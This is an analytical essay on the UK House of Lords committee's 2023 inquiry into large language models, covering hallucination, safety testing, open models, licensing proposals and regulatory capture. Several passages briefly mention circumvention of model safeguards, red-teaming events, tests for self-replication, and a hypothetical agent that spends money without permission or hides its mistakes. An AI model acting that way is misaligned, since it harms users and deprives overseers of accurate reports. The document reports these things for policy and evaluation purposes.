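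Harding returned to part of the problem when she asked where liability should fall. Sherman said that the company that builds the model should be responsible for the training data and for being open about what the model can and cannot do, the company that puts it into a product for making sure it suits the purpose, and users for their own irresponsible use. Larter broadly agreed. Neither said who should act if a fault in the model itself were discovered after thousands of businesses had adopted it. A builder that knew about the fault might have no access to the businesses' copies, and the businesses, which could replace them, might never hear about it.

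The committee found in its report that the authorities had limited options for ordering a developer to recall a model or a website to take one down. On this point it cited the AI minister and written evidence from an organisation called Reset, but not Sherman's reply, which was the only answer either company had given to the question in public session.

### Google DeepMind on false answers and safety checks

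On the afternoon of the second hearing, four regulators gave evidence before the developers did, according to the law firm Akin's *Digital Lords Committee Hears Evidence From Artificial Intelligence (AI) Firms And Regulators* (2023). Kamall asked about hallucination again and got a more technical answer. Andrulis explained that developers train language models to continue patterns in text and that nothing in this training has to do with truth, so a false answer is not a failure of the learning method. Kamall asked whether a model could simply say "I don't know". Andrulis said that developers could train one to do so, or add software that detects improbable answers, but he called this "a bit of a hack".

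According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, Ghahramani said Google had tested language models in-house for a long time, partly because it did not want to lower the quality of the information its users received. When Google released its chatbot, Bard, it added a button for checking an answer through Google Search. It also showed several drafts of each answer, which could contradict one another, to discourage people from trusting any of them completely.

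Both features leave the checking to the user. Ghahramani later described an approach that would shift more of it to the developer. A language model writes a first draft, a second system compares its statements with original sources, and the software removes whatever it cannot support, all within a few seconds. He said larger models tended to hallucinate a little less, but that making models larger was not the answer. He gave no error rate for Bard, so the peers could not judge how well any of this worked.

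Ghahramani described wider safety checks later, in reply to Baroness Fraser. He mentioned a 2021 taxonomy that sorts 21 language-model risks into six groups, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Such a list helps a company avoid overlooking a type of harm, but it does not measure how close a particular model is to causing it. Ghahramani also said that Google used internal and external red teaming, and he valued the new AI Safety Institute as a third party that could assess models.

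Fraser asked whether people could have "sufficient confidence and assurance" in companies' own testing before release. Ghahramani replied that work was always necessary after release as well. He gave the example of Google Search, where people ask how to make a bomb or whether a drug is safe with a certain medical condition. His answer implied that testing before release is not enough. The example depends on Google's control of its search engine, which it can correct every day. A company that has published its model's weights cannot correct other people's copies, so it has more need of the confidence in testing before release that Ghahramani declined to express.

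### The search for warning indicators

Fraser began by saying that health and some other fields have agreed terms, a risk register and indicators to watch, but that AI did not seem to have any warning indicators. She asked what people should look for. When she pressed for an answer, Andrulis said there were "some ideas" about what to look for but did not describe any.

He did point out that models had already surprised leading researchers, which is a serious difficulty for anyone designing an indicator. Developers have to guess which abilities will matter and devise tests for them before they appear, so a model may develop an ability that nobody thought to test for.

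Fraser instead asked Ghahramani how quickly companies and governments should agree on safety standards. Ghahramani replied that people needed to watch both present and longer-term risks. The present risks he named were bias, misinformation, toxic content and phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. For more complex systems, he gave the example of a language model that can use your bank account and book you a flight, which could "go terribly wrong". When Fraser asked again about timing, Ghahramani gave no date or indicator, but said that he hoped the Institute would be running quickly and that Google was already working on the problem.

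His example could have led to a test. A developer could give a model a simulated bank account and a series of bookings to make, and count how often it spends money without permission. If the count rose from one version to the next, or the model began to hide its mistakes, the company would have a measurable sign of trouble before customers lost anything. In its document for the Bletchley summit, Google DeepMind (2023) already expected the next generation of models to handle complex tasks involving memory, planning and outside tools, and said that responsible developers had to anticipate the risks.

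In 2023 the peers heard about a list of risks and about red teaming, but not about a measurement that Google would use to decide when to stop. Google later adopted something close to what Fraser had asked for. In a 2025 report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Google described "early warning evaluations", which test how close a model is to "critical capability levels". These are abilities that the company considers dangerous enough to need extra protection. Google leaves a safety buffer so that an alert comes before the model reaches such a level.

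### Whether transparency about a model shows how safe it is

When Lord Hall suggested that transparency mattered, Ghahramani agreed but said it was "not a panacea", and added, "Systems are not models". He argued that someone who knew the value of every parameter in a large language model, which may have hundreds of billions of them, still would not know how the finished product affects the person using it. That effect also depends on what a company builds around the model, including its guard rails and security stops, and on how the product interacts with the public.

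He is right that the same model can be fairly safe in one product and dangerous in another. A model that summarises a customer's bank statements may mislead the customer, but one that has permission to make payments can empty the account. Andrulis had made a related point earlier, saying that the technology people build around models "massively enhances" what they can do. His example was agents, which are systems that let a model carry out tasks by using other software. If a developer tests a model only as a chatbot and a customer then connects it to email, a web browser and a payment system, the original test may not cover the abilities that matter most.

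Ghahramani went further and said that transparency about models "does not go far". His example supports only part of this claim. It shows that a long list of parameters is close to useless to a regulator or customer, but a company can also publish its test results, say what kinds of data it used and list known faults, as Microsoft partly does in its transparency notes. A company planning to let a model make payments would want to know if the model had ignored spending limits in the developer's tests, even though the finished product would need its own tests.

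The distinction also complicates safety testing for open models. When Google runs Bard, it puts its own safeguards around the model, and an inspector can test the whole product. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people decide what safeguards, if any, to put around it. An inspector who tests one well-protected product then learns little about what somebody could do with the model after removing the safeguards. For a model like Llama 2, outsiders need to know what dangerous abilities the model itself has, as well as how the developer's own chatbot behaves.

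Andrulis had a different complaint about secrecy, that large companies were relying on models they could access only through programming interfaces and could not examine or run on their own premises. He thought this much more critical than whether developers documented their training data. His firm sold models to such companies, so he had an interest in the argument, just as Google had an interest in playing down the value of opening up its models. The peers did not ask the two men to respond to each other on this point.

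Ghahramani's distinction fit the approach to regulation he preferred, in which authorities judge AI by its use in transport, medicine or finance. A medical regulator is well placed to decide whether a diagnostic product is safe for patients, but it may lack both the staff and the powers to find out whether the underlying model could also help someone make a pathogen. Tests of finished products can therefore complement but not replace tests of the model for dangerous capabilities.

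### Where the questioning stopped

Small follow-up questions often got the most useful answers. Ghahramani first told Fraser only that "we" needed to act at every level of risk. When she asked whom he meant, he brought up red teaming and outside assessment. Harding asked Sherman a series of short questions about regulation until he moved from a general dislike of licensing to proposing a definite alternative. Nobody questioned him that way about recall or the bioweapons tests on Llama 2.

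Limited time was part of the reason. The hearing of 14 November began at 2.05 pm and probably lasted about an hour, since Lord Griffiths remarked near the end that the fourth oral question of the day was about to begin in the chamber. The two companies shared the session, and four of its ten numbered questions were about copyright. At the hearing a week later, four of the seventeen were about copyright. Andrulis joined that hearing by video link from Germany while travelling, with bad wi-fi. Stowell cut short one subject at each hearing because of the time.

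The choice of witnesses also affected the evidence. The policy executives from Microsoft and Meta could explain their companies' positions, but an engineer who had run the red-teaming exercises might have been able to explain how the testers measured danger and what they had failed to test. Ghahramani, a researcher, gave more detailed answers on hallucination but described Google's safety testing in general terms, and the peers did not ask him for an example of a release that the testing had changed or delayed. The companies have continued to send policy staff to Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) lists Sherman again, alongside a general manager from Microsoft.

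The committee could have made up for some of this by asking for documents. UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications includes Stowell's letters to ten regulators on 14 September 2023, all ten replies, and several letters to and from the department responsible for AI. It includes no letter sent after the hearings asking Meta, Microsoft or Google DeepMind for test results. Sherman had offered to share Meta's next transparency report, which was to cover its work on AI and misinformation, but the list includes no letter from Meta enclosing it.

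Google gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 March 2026, then wrote to its chair with additional information the committee had requested (Google, 2026). Meta sent written answers to five questions from the same hearing (Meta, 2026). That inquiry concerned social media and misinformation, but the Lords committee could also have followed up in writing in 2023. It could have asked Meta for the report on Llama 2's bioweapons tests, in confidence if necessary, and had its specialist adviser read it.

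## What outside witnesses said about the companies' safeguards

Without the companies' test reports, the peers had to compare the developers' accounts with what other people knew. They heard from the head of the government's new testing team, a cybersecurity firm, a counter-disinformation firm, academics, a research institute, four regulators and the government's chief scientist. These witnesses mostly offered expert judgement. A few had measured something, but none described auditing a developer's safety process.

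### Government testing had only just begun

Ian Hogarth, who had to sell some of his investments in AI firms to chair the Frontier AI Taskforce, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee at its first hearing that the government did not want to rely on "companies marking their own homework". His main example was the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's account of its own tests. He called it an earnest effort and did not point to any mistake in it, but he objected to a system in which nobody outside the company could check the work.

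When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Hogarth had since hired specialists who would run their own evaluations, such as testing how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. He gave no results because the team was eleven weeks old. His evidence shows how little the state could check when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but not how well GPT-4's safeguards worked.

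Hogarth also thought a closed model gave a government more control, but he complained that outsiders "literally do not know" what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Such secrecy makes it harder to tell when a model should be switched off. As for open models, he said criminals had already adapted open image generators to make child sexual abuse material. That example concerns images rather than text, but it is firmer evidence of misuse than most of what the peers heard about language models.

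Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion, gave evidence beside Hogarth. He described an event in Las Vegas the previous month where researchers sent hundreds of thousands of messages to language models, including one of his company's, trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. He did not say how often they succeeded. He also said that methods for measuring reliability were "very underdeveloped".

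### What Lyric Jain's figure measured

Lyric Jain is the founder of Logically, a British firm that tracks disinformation for governments and social media platforms. On 19 September he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his firm had tried a sample of disinformation prompts on models with safeguards, and that 85 per cent got through. In its report, the committee restated this as safeguards preventing only 15 per cent of disinformation-related prompts.

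Jain did not name the study, but he was probably referring to one his firm had published in July. According to Logically's *New Research Reveals Scale of Threat Posed by AI-generated Images* (2023), Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion accepted more than 85 per cent of prompts asking for fake evidence to support false or misleading claims. All three tools make pictures, but peers investigating language models could easily have thought that Jain meant chatbots, and the committee did not explain the difference in its report. Only DALL-E 2 came from one of the four large developers in the inquiry, OpenAI, so the figure does not measure Google's, Meta's or Microsoft's safeguards.

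Logically's researchers wrote prompts for pictures that would seem to support stories such as a "stolen" American election or the hacking of Indian voting machines, and recorded whether each tool accepted the prompt. They tested 22 stories about American elections, and all three tools accepted 91 per cent of them at the first attempt, according to The Next Web's *Generative AI could undermine upcoming elections in US and India, startup warns* (2023). Stable Diffusion accepted every prompt. A week before Jain's appearance, Brooks had told the peers that by some estimates Stable Diffusion produced about 80 per cent of the world's AI-generated images.

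A tool can accept a prompt without producing convincing disinformation. One prompt asked for security camera footage of a man carrying ballots in a building in Nevada. Someone could use such a picture as fake evidence of fraud, but election workers do carry ballots, and a magazine might want to illustrate that. The test also did not measure how many harmless requests the tools refused, so a tool that blocked everything would have got a perfect score. Logically found that most of the pictures were poor, though it argued that crude fakes can still do damage. The Next Web pointed out that the firm stood to gain from stronger measures against disinformation.

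The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, later tried 40 prompts about the American election on four image generators, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator, and got pictures containing election disinformation in 41 per cent of the 160 test runs. This shows that products from two of the companies in the inquiry were still producing such pictures in an election year. It doesn't show that safeguards had improved since Logically's test, because the prompts and most of the tools were different, and the Center counted the pictures that tools produced instead of the prompts they accepted.

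Jain's cost estimate was less solid. He said that Russia's online campaign during the 2016 American election had cost $10 million to $20 million, and that experts believed someone could now repeat it for about $1,000. He added that 60 to 80 per cent of the original money had gone on early work such as writing and testing messages, which a model could automate. But even if a model did all that work for free, the rest of a $10 million campaign would still cost at least $2 million. The committee reported a narrower and more plausible claim, that $1,000 would pay for comparable disinformation *materials*.

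Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI did not have the outsized effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Logically may have been right that the filters were weak, but this was a poor predictor of what would happen in elections.

### Cyberattacks and the limits of safety training

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said the firm saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the cyberattacks it handled itself. From monitoring other attacks, it had anecdotal evidence of criminals using AI for fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices. In its own research, language models gave attackers small gains in efficiency and capability. Anley judged the overall increase in risk to be small to moderate, but worth watching because ransomware had already made the situation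 much worse.

Anley's evidence was some of the best-grounded the committee received, though he gave no number of incidents. It also doesn't show whether the companies' safeguards were working. Attackers may have given up when a chatbot refused to help, or they may not have needed one. They may also have used one undetected, since investigators usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a phishing email. Anley thought outside validation and some benchmarking were important, particularly for models that make security decisions, such as whether a face belongs to a particular person.

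Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, told the inquiry that several research groups, including his own, had shown that users could circumvent the safeguards of the time. He did not say how often this worked or on which companies' models. Even so, his evidence is a good reason for caution about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI and Meta had listed among their precautions. Russell thought the whole approach was mistaken because developers first built a system they did not understand and then tried to make it safe.

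Russell wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, as the designers of nuclear power stations do. Those designers must show a regulator that the risk of failure is low enough before they can build. He doubted that any developer could guarantee that its language model would not copy itself. The Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 would not have met this standard, because a guarantee would also have to cover conditions nobody had tried. Russell proposed that self-replication, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons should each disqualify a model during testing, or trigger an immediate recall after release.

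Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of failure because they understand how each part works, which makes Russell's comparison difficult to apply to language models. McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the peers in November that an equation could describe every step in applying nuclear physics, but that this was not true of language models. Taken literally, Russell's standard might therefore stop developers from releasing any advanced model for years. He would probably reply that he intended this, since he wanted the rule to force companies to learn to design systems they could predict and control.

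Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, was less worried. He did not see a strong risk of the models causing human extinction, and said researchers had a good sense of where problems such as hallucination came from. But he warned against relying on the models for medical treatment or other decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, which Baroness Harding called a "quite strong set of health and safety warnings". Russell added that OpenAI gave its users similar advice in writing. Blunsom's warning is more persuasive because his company had a commercial reason to play the problem down, though he gave no error rates for any model.

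### The leak of Meta's LLaMA model

The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked about a week after Meta released the model to researchers in February 2023. The committee wrote that hate speech chatbots "reportedly" followed, citing a single article published that June by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network. It discussed the leak under the heading of terrorism but did not link the chatbots to any attack or say how many people used them.

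The leak is also a poor test of a model's ability to refuse requests. The first LLaMA was a base model that Meta had not trained to behave as a safe chatbot, so it had few built-in safeguards for users to defeat. In July, after the leak, Meta promised the White House that it would protect unreleased weights from theft. It had published the weights of Llama 2, its main language model, three days earlier, so the promise hardly applied to that model.

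### What regulators could demand from developers

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that many risks come from developers' decisions, but that very few British regulators could examine those decisions. He said that if a firm builds a medical device on a general-purpose model, the medicines regulator can insist that the model must not discriminate in that device, but cannot make the developer fix the same fault for the model's other users. Recruitment, where discrimination is an obvious danger, had no regulator of its own.

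Birtwistle expected any new law to take months or years. He thought governments should meanwhile get detailed voluntary commitments on testing and sharing information from the companies at Bletchley, then make those commitments the basis of legal accountability. He also warned that regulation gets harder once businesses depend on a technology. His evidence was policy analysis that drew on the institute's study of British regulation, and he did not claim to have inspected any company's safety work.

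Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, thought that many regulators already had enough power. She cited a preliminary enforcement notice that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had issued to Snap over its chatbot. Birtwistle replied that this was true of perhaps five or six regulators, and that dozens of others lacked such powers. Holden's example also does not contradict his main point, because the notice went to Snap rather than OpenAI, whose technology Snap had used to build the chatbot.

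Four regulators answered similar questions from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 21 November.

| Regulator | Its reach over model developers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law covers developers as well as the businesses that use their models | Applies only where they process personal data |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Competition and consumer law apply to the whole supply chain | Models are complex, and the authority needs the right information to investigate them |
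| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Believes that its powers extend to developers | Had not tested those powers; developers may be abroad |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Mainly supervises the services that people use | A developer's liability depends on its role in the service |

None of these powers amounts to a general duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Even within their own fields, the regulators were unsure of some answers. Harding asked Ofcom's witness, Yih-Choung Teh, who would be liable if an app used a language model that harmed children. He said the law focused on the service, and the model developer's position would "depend".

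Baroness Stowell noticed that Hayley Fletcher of the Competition and Markets Authority sounded more confident than the authority had in its letter, which described quite limited abilities to interrogate AI. Fletcher, who was standing in at short notice, accepted that there were limitations but said the authority had the tools it needed so far. Teh was optimistic about the specialists Ofcom had recruited. Anna Boaden of the equality regulator was less optimistic because its budget had stayed the same for ten years, a cut of about 30 per cent after inflation, and she expected legal cases about AI to cost far more than it could afford. None of the four witnesses described examining a frontier developer's safety tests.

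### How much the government itself knew

A week later, McLean told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there were no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe because scientists lacked an "engineer's description" of the steps that would lead from existing models to disaster. They did have one for how a single case of swine flu becomes a pandemic. She thought measurements of misinformation were better, but measurements of models' accuracy were not very good.

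McLean also complained that AI researchers had no strong tradition of making sure others could reproduce their results. Nobody could repeat the "rigorous testing" that OpenAI says it carries out, for example, without knowing what the tests were. When Harding asked about regulating models like medicines, McLean said that new drugs are tested in test tubes, then usually in animals, then in very small numbers of people. AI did not yet have an equivalent of even these early tests, and the AI Safety Institute would have to devise them. So even if ministers had had the power to block unsafe models in 2023, they would have had no agreed test for identifying them.

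Witnesses disagreed about how much expertise the government already had. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about a shortage, since he had been working with government for seven years. But Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a former member of the government's AI Council, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that ministers had disbanded the council that year and that no independent board was advising them on AI. McLean said that very few senior civil servants had a deep scientific background. Someone had recently shown her an experiment in which every treatment was different and nothing was repeated, so nobody could interpret the results. She wanted more officials who would spot such a problem at once.

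McLean agreed that regulators might need more money and skills, and suggested that staff move between regulators and the companies they regulate. Stowell pointed out that this could lead to regulatory capture. McLean did not deny it, but thought regulators needed the expertise badly enough to look for ways to manage the risk.

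## Rules the companies asked for and the finding on regulatory capture

Three of the four large developers had told the peers what rules they wanted by the time McLean suggested that regulators exchange staff with AI companies. OpenAI gave its views in writing a week later. None of the four opposed regulation outright, but they disagreed about what a developer should have to do before releasing a model and who should check it. Their answers tended to suit the way each company made money.

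### What each company proposed

Owen Larter of Microsoft gave the most detailed answer. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, he divided the technology into three layers and wanted different rules for each. The top layer is applications, such as a chatbot or a system that helps a bank decide who gets a loan, which he would leave to existing laws and sector regulators. The middle layer is models, and developers of the most capable ones would need a licence. To get it, they would have to show that they had thoroughly tested and red-teamed the model and dealt with the risks they found. They would also have to protect the model from theft and share information with governments. The bottom layer is infrastructure, and companies that run the huge data centres where developers train these models would also need a licence and strict security.

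Larter justified the data-centre licence only on security grounds, but the licence would also help a government notice a dangerous project. A developer can keep a model secret while training it, but training requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies own that many. Microsoft, which does, would have been among the first companies to need a licence and among the few that could easily meet the conditions.

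Larter meant the licence for models to cover only those more capable than any that existed in November 2023, so GPT-4, which powered Microsoft's own Bing Chat, would not have needed one.

Rob Sherman of Meta broadly agreed with Larter but questioned the licences. He said that companies as large as Microsoft or Meta could cope with advance approval but smaller ones could not manage the overhead, so licensing would limit competition. Baroness Harding asked what an upfront regime would look like without a licence. Sherman pointed to proposals in the EU, under which a company assesses its own model and takes on further duties if the results reach a threshold. The company must document the assessment before it releases the model but does not need to wait for permission.

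Harding then suggested a comparison with company accounts. The government does not sign off every firm's annual report, but firms have to show in a standard way that their figures are accurate. Sherman replied, "Yes, that is exactly right," and said a regulator could "come behind" and assess the company's work.

The comparison makes Meta's proposal look stronger than it is. A large British company must pay an independent auditor to examine its accounts, but Sherman did not mention an outside auditor. Under his proposal, the company would do the assessment and a regulator might review it later. Auditors also follow standards developed over generations, whereas Sherman said that agreeing on standards for AI was one of the next steps after Bletchley. And a company can correct a mistake in its published accounts, but if a regulator finds a mistake in the assessment of an open model, nobody can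 recall the copies already downloaded.

Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that AI was "too important a technology not to regulate", but too important to regulate badly. He wanted rules for each sector and use, with lighter ones for entertainment, where the risks are smaller. He added that existing laws already covered many of the harms people might do with a language model, though AI could increase the scale of those harms. He welcomed the government's White Paper, which took much the same approach. Of the four proposals, Google DeepMind's would have changed British policy the least.

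The committee asked OpenAI whether further regulation was needed or would stifle innovation. OpenAI called it "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety" while keeping the benefits accessible. It supported work on the science of measuring risk and on independent red teaming. It wrote that better evaluations would help policymakers determine "which systems should be subject to heightened safety obligations", but did not say what those obligations should be.

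OpenAI had a point about the order of work, because there was no agreed test for danger. But it wanted to postpone binding rules until the science improved, and it suggested no date or interim rule. Sam Altman had been more definite in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work above a certain scale of capability. OpenAI did not mention licences in its evidence to the Lords. Baroness Stowell had planned to ask the company in person about its reported threat to stop operating in the EU because of the forthcoming AI Act. No one from OpenAI was at the hearing, so she told Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha that she would have asked.

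### Open models and company strategy

If Microsoft's proposed licence required developers to protect a model's weights from theft, Meta could not have openly released any model that needed a licence, because open release lets anyone download the weights. Larter did not spell this out. He said only that for highly capable models open release "may likely not be appropriate". The peers did not ask whether the licence would amount to a ban on open release, so Sherman never had to say whether he objected because of the paperwork for small firms or the effect on Meta's own releases.

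Sherman said that publishing models lets small businesses and researchers use models they could never afford to build, lets outside developers improve them and find security flaws, and lets governments and academics study how they work. The Bishop of Leeds asked whether the main motive was the company's benefit or the good of society. Sherman said that Meta could achieve both. He had already conceded that its support for open source was "not only altruistic", explaining that people would use Meta's services more if they had better tools for creating things to share.

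Two months earlier, Ian Hogarth had been blunter about the business logic, telling the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that companies have long opened up one layer of a technology to compete in another and undermine a rival. His example was Google, which developed Android to catch up with Apple's iPhone. The same reasoning fits Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising and so loses few sales by giving a language model away. The free model may draw customers from companies that charge for theirs, and Meta can use the improvements outsiders make to it.

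Microsoft's interests were more mixed than Meta's. It backed OpenAI's closed models, but it also owned GitHub, where programmers share open-source code, and rented computers to customers who might run anybody's models. Those interests fit the position it had also taken in writing, which favoured open models except for the most powerful. Ghahramani pointed out that a developer can give regulators or public bodies access through a programming interface without publishing the model. He also argued against opening everything because creators would find it harder to protect their rights once anyone could do what they liked with a model. OpenAI gave no view on open models in its evidence.

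Closed models had drawbacks unrelated to Meta's strategy. Hogarth said that the company with the best model attracts the most customers and can then afford to train the next one, so the "rich get richer". He also questioned whether the government should feed sensitive taxpayer data into a system that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic controls. Ben Brooks of Stability AI argued that a hospital or bank could inspect an open model, adapt it and keep its data in-house. But he admitted that responsibility becomes unclear when one company trains a model, another adjusts it and a third builds the chatbot.

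The government was undecided about open models, and the companies' arguments did not resolve its concern. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said he would be very much in favour of open models if they could stay frozen at their current abilities, but he worried about what the next generation would let malicious people do. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also declined to take a side. It thought releasing models without guardrails could pose credible risks, and that a market of closed models could leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers. OpenUK, which represents people and businesses working on open technology, wanted rules that distinguished between types of openness, as the law does between cars and lorries. Getty Images, which sells photographs, feared that such distinctions might exempt open models from their obligations.

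The committee also considered the national interest. According to government figures it cited, the UK had around 3,170 AI companies, 88 per cent of them small or very small. Few were likely to build their own large language models, and the committee thought these companies would benefit most from a combination of open and closed models.

### How regulation could protect the largest firms

The committee said regulatory capture might happen through lobbying, through groupthink, or because officials without technical knowledge come to rely on a narrow group of private experts. It does not require bribery, or even bad faith. The witnesses' warnings together form an argument with four premises.

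The argument begins with officials' lack of expertise, and Hogarth's account of DSIT was good evidence of this. He explained that brilliant academics had left universities for private laboratories over the previous decade because only companies could raise enough money to build the largest systems. Neil Lawrence disputed Hogarth's account of the shortage but still thought software engineers had "an incredible amount of power over Governments".

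The second premise is that officials who lack knowledge get it from a few firms. The committee noted that witnesses wanted closer links with industry, including staff exchanges, and that large technology companies were reportedly funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy. It also reported a concern that people who had built the models dominated the debate about safety, drawing attention towards catastrophic risk and away from bias, unreliability and copyright infringement in existing products.

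At the first hearing, Harding had pointed out that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, which she saw as a sign of a narrow outlook. The board included two senior national security officials and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had previously worked at OpenAI. Hogarth replied that he had had only eleven weeks, and named a practising doctor on the board who could speak for patients. The board's membership is evidence of a limited range of views, but not of commercial influence, since most of those he named did not work for AI companies.

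The third premise, that dominant firms will use their access to argue for rules that their rivals cannot afford, was the most contentious. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant firms would turn their economic power into influence over regulation. Lawrence saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" because big technology companies were dominant and did not want newcomers to disrupt them. The committee also cited OpenUK's concern.

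If the first three premises hold, competition shrinks, because complying with a rule often costs a small firm about as much as a large one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a licence costs every developer £5 million a year in tests, security staff and paperwork.

| Invented example | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | £20 billion | £20 million |
| Annual cost of the licence | £5 million | £5 million |
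| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 25% |

The expense would be negligible for the large firm but would take a quarter of the small one's income. A delay could do further damage. Suppose the small firm has £9 million in the bank, spends £1 million a month and cannot sell its model until a regulator approves it. If approval takes six months, it will have spent two thirds of its money before its first sale, while the large firm can pay its staff with income from other products. The harm to competition comes from the fixed cost and the wait. A charge of 1 per cent of revenue would cost the large firm £200 million and the small one £200,000, and neither would gain an advantage.

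Andrulis gave the committee a small developer's view of this problem. He complained that the EU was placing a heavy burden on producers of general-purpose models regardless of how customers used them, and diverting creative energy from innovation to compliance. His customers included entertainment companies, for which a rude or inaccurate answer hardly mattered. He did not say how much compliance would cost Aleph Alpha.

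### Would licences have shut out small developers?

The licence Microsoft proposed might have spared small firms like the one in the example. If it applied only to models that cost more than £100 million to train, a company with £20 million a year would never need one, because it could not afford to build such a model. For a company that could, an extra £5 million would add 5 per cent to a £100 million training bill. Brooks told the peers that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, which he called "an insurmountable barrier to entry". The price of computing had therefore excluded most competitors from the frontier before anyone proposed a licence.

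Any threshold would soon need updating. Hogarth said that when OpenAI trained GPT-3 there was one model on that scale, and that by September 2023 there must have been more than a hundred. He expected about ten on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. If a licence depended on a fixed level of capability, more firms, including smaller ones, would need one each year unless officials kept raising the level. If it depended on the cost of training, models with the same dangerous abilities would fall below the threshold as computing got cheaper. Larter did not say how he would set the threshold or who would update it.

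Licensing could also harm small firms that do not need a licence themselves. Brooks said his company had adapted Llama 2 within days of its release, and that people had downloaded the adapted version about 300,000 times in the following month. If licensing stopped Meta from publishing later models, companies like his would have weaker models to build on. This seems a more serious danger for British business than the cost of a licence, although the committee did not put it this way.

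The companies' interests do not show that their proposals were wrong. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor with no language model to sell, wanted a much heavier burden on developers than Microsoft did. Brooks, whose company depended on open release, told the committee that developers of the largest models would in future have to pass robust evaluations before releasing them. He also announced that his company was signing the White House commitments that day. Testing before release is hard to dismiss as a trick to keep competitors out when both a regulator's critics and the firms it might favour accept such testing. The case against a licence is stronger on the questions of who grants permission and what it costs.

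Those who warned about capture also had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invested in AI start-ups, which would probably grow faster under lighter rules. Brooks, whose company's main products were open models, wanted the government to make "open innovation and competition" an explicit objective. OpenUK represented a sector that restrictions on open release would hurt. Lawrence's interests were less obvious. He held a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind and had worked for Amazon, so he was criticising companies he had connections with. He also accepted that giving powerful models to bad actors was a serious concern, which makes his warning more persuasive than one that treats every safety concern as a sales tactic.

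Meta's objection was also lobbying, though Sherman presented it as concern for smaller competitors. Larter made a similar argument about copyright, saying that only very large companies would be able to train models if data became too hard to obtain. Both men were opposing rules that their own companies had reason to dislike.

The committee's evidence better supports a finding that regulatory capture was a risk than that it had happened. The committee identified no British rule that a company had obtained at the public's expense. Microsoft wanted a licensing requirement and had not got one. But capture can also consist of an absence of rules, and the government's light approach suited several of the largest developers. To investigate that possibility, the committee would have needed records of the developers' meetings with ministers and earlier drafts of the policy, neither of which its report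 discusses.

### What the committee recommended

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It still wanted government to work closely with industry, because officials needed the expertise, but with stronger protections. When the committee had asked Camrose what DSIT was doing about the problem, he talked about removing barriers to innovation for smaller companies and did not suggest that the department would introduce new governance measures.

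The committee wanted ministers to make competition in the AI market an explicit policy objective and to keep competition under close review with the Competition and Markets Authority. It said the government need not prefer open models to closed ones, but should ensure that its rules did not stifle low-risk open models.

The committee also proposed changes to how DSIT and the regulators made decisions. It said officials should get better technical training, measure how new policies and standards affect competition, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. They should also seek outside criticism and have people attack draft policies to find weaknesses, a form of red teaming that some parts of government already used. The committee wanted these measures to cover internal policy work, dealings with industry and decisions to commission outside advice.

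Suppose a company seconds an engineer to help DSIT draft a testing standard, and the draft requires a kind of computer that only three firms own. An official with good technical training might notice. A colleague assigned to attack the draft might ask who benefits from it, and a small developer could object once the department published it. None of them would need to prove that the engineer meant to help the company. But consultation has a weakness, because large companies can pay staff to write detailed replies and small ones often cannot.

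The committee treated conflicts of interest separately and used Hogarth as its example. He and his investment platform had invested extensively in businesses connected with the policy he would lead. At the first hearing he told the peers that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary (its most senior official), and agreed to sell some of them. He called this "a reasonably expensive thing to do" for an unpaid job. He said he had invested in "some of these companies" but did not name them.

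Stowell said at the hearing that publishing the arrangements would protect Hogarth, who welcomed scrutiny. She wrote to Munby on 22 September 2023. Munby replied that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and she could not make it public. Munby described the general approach and offered a meeting. The committee later discussed the matter with her in private and said it was reassured by how seriously the government took it.

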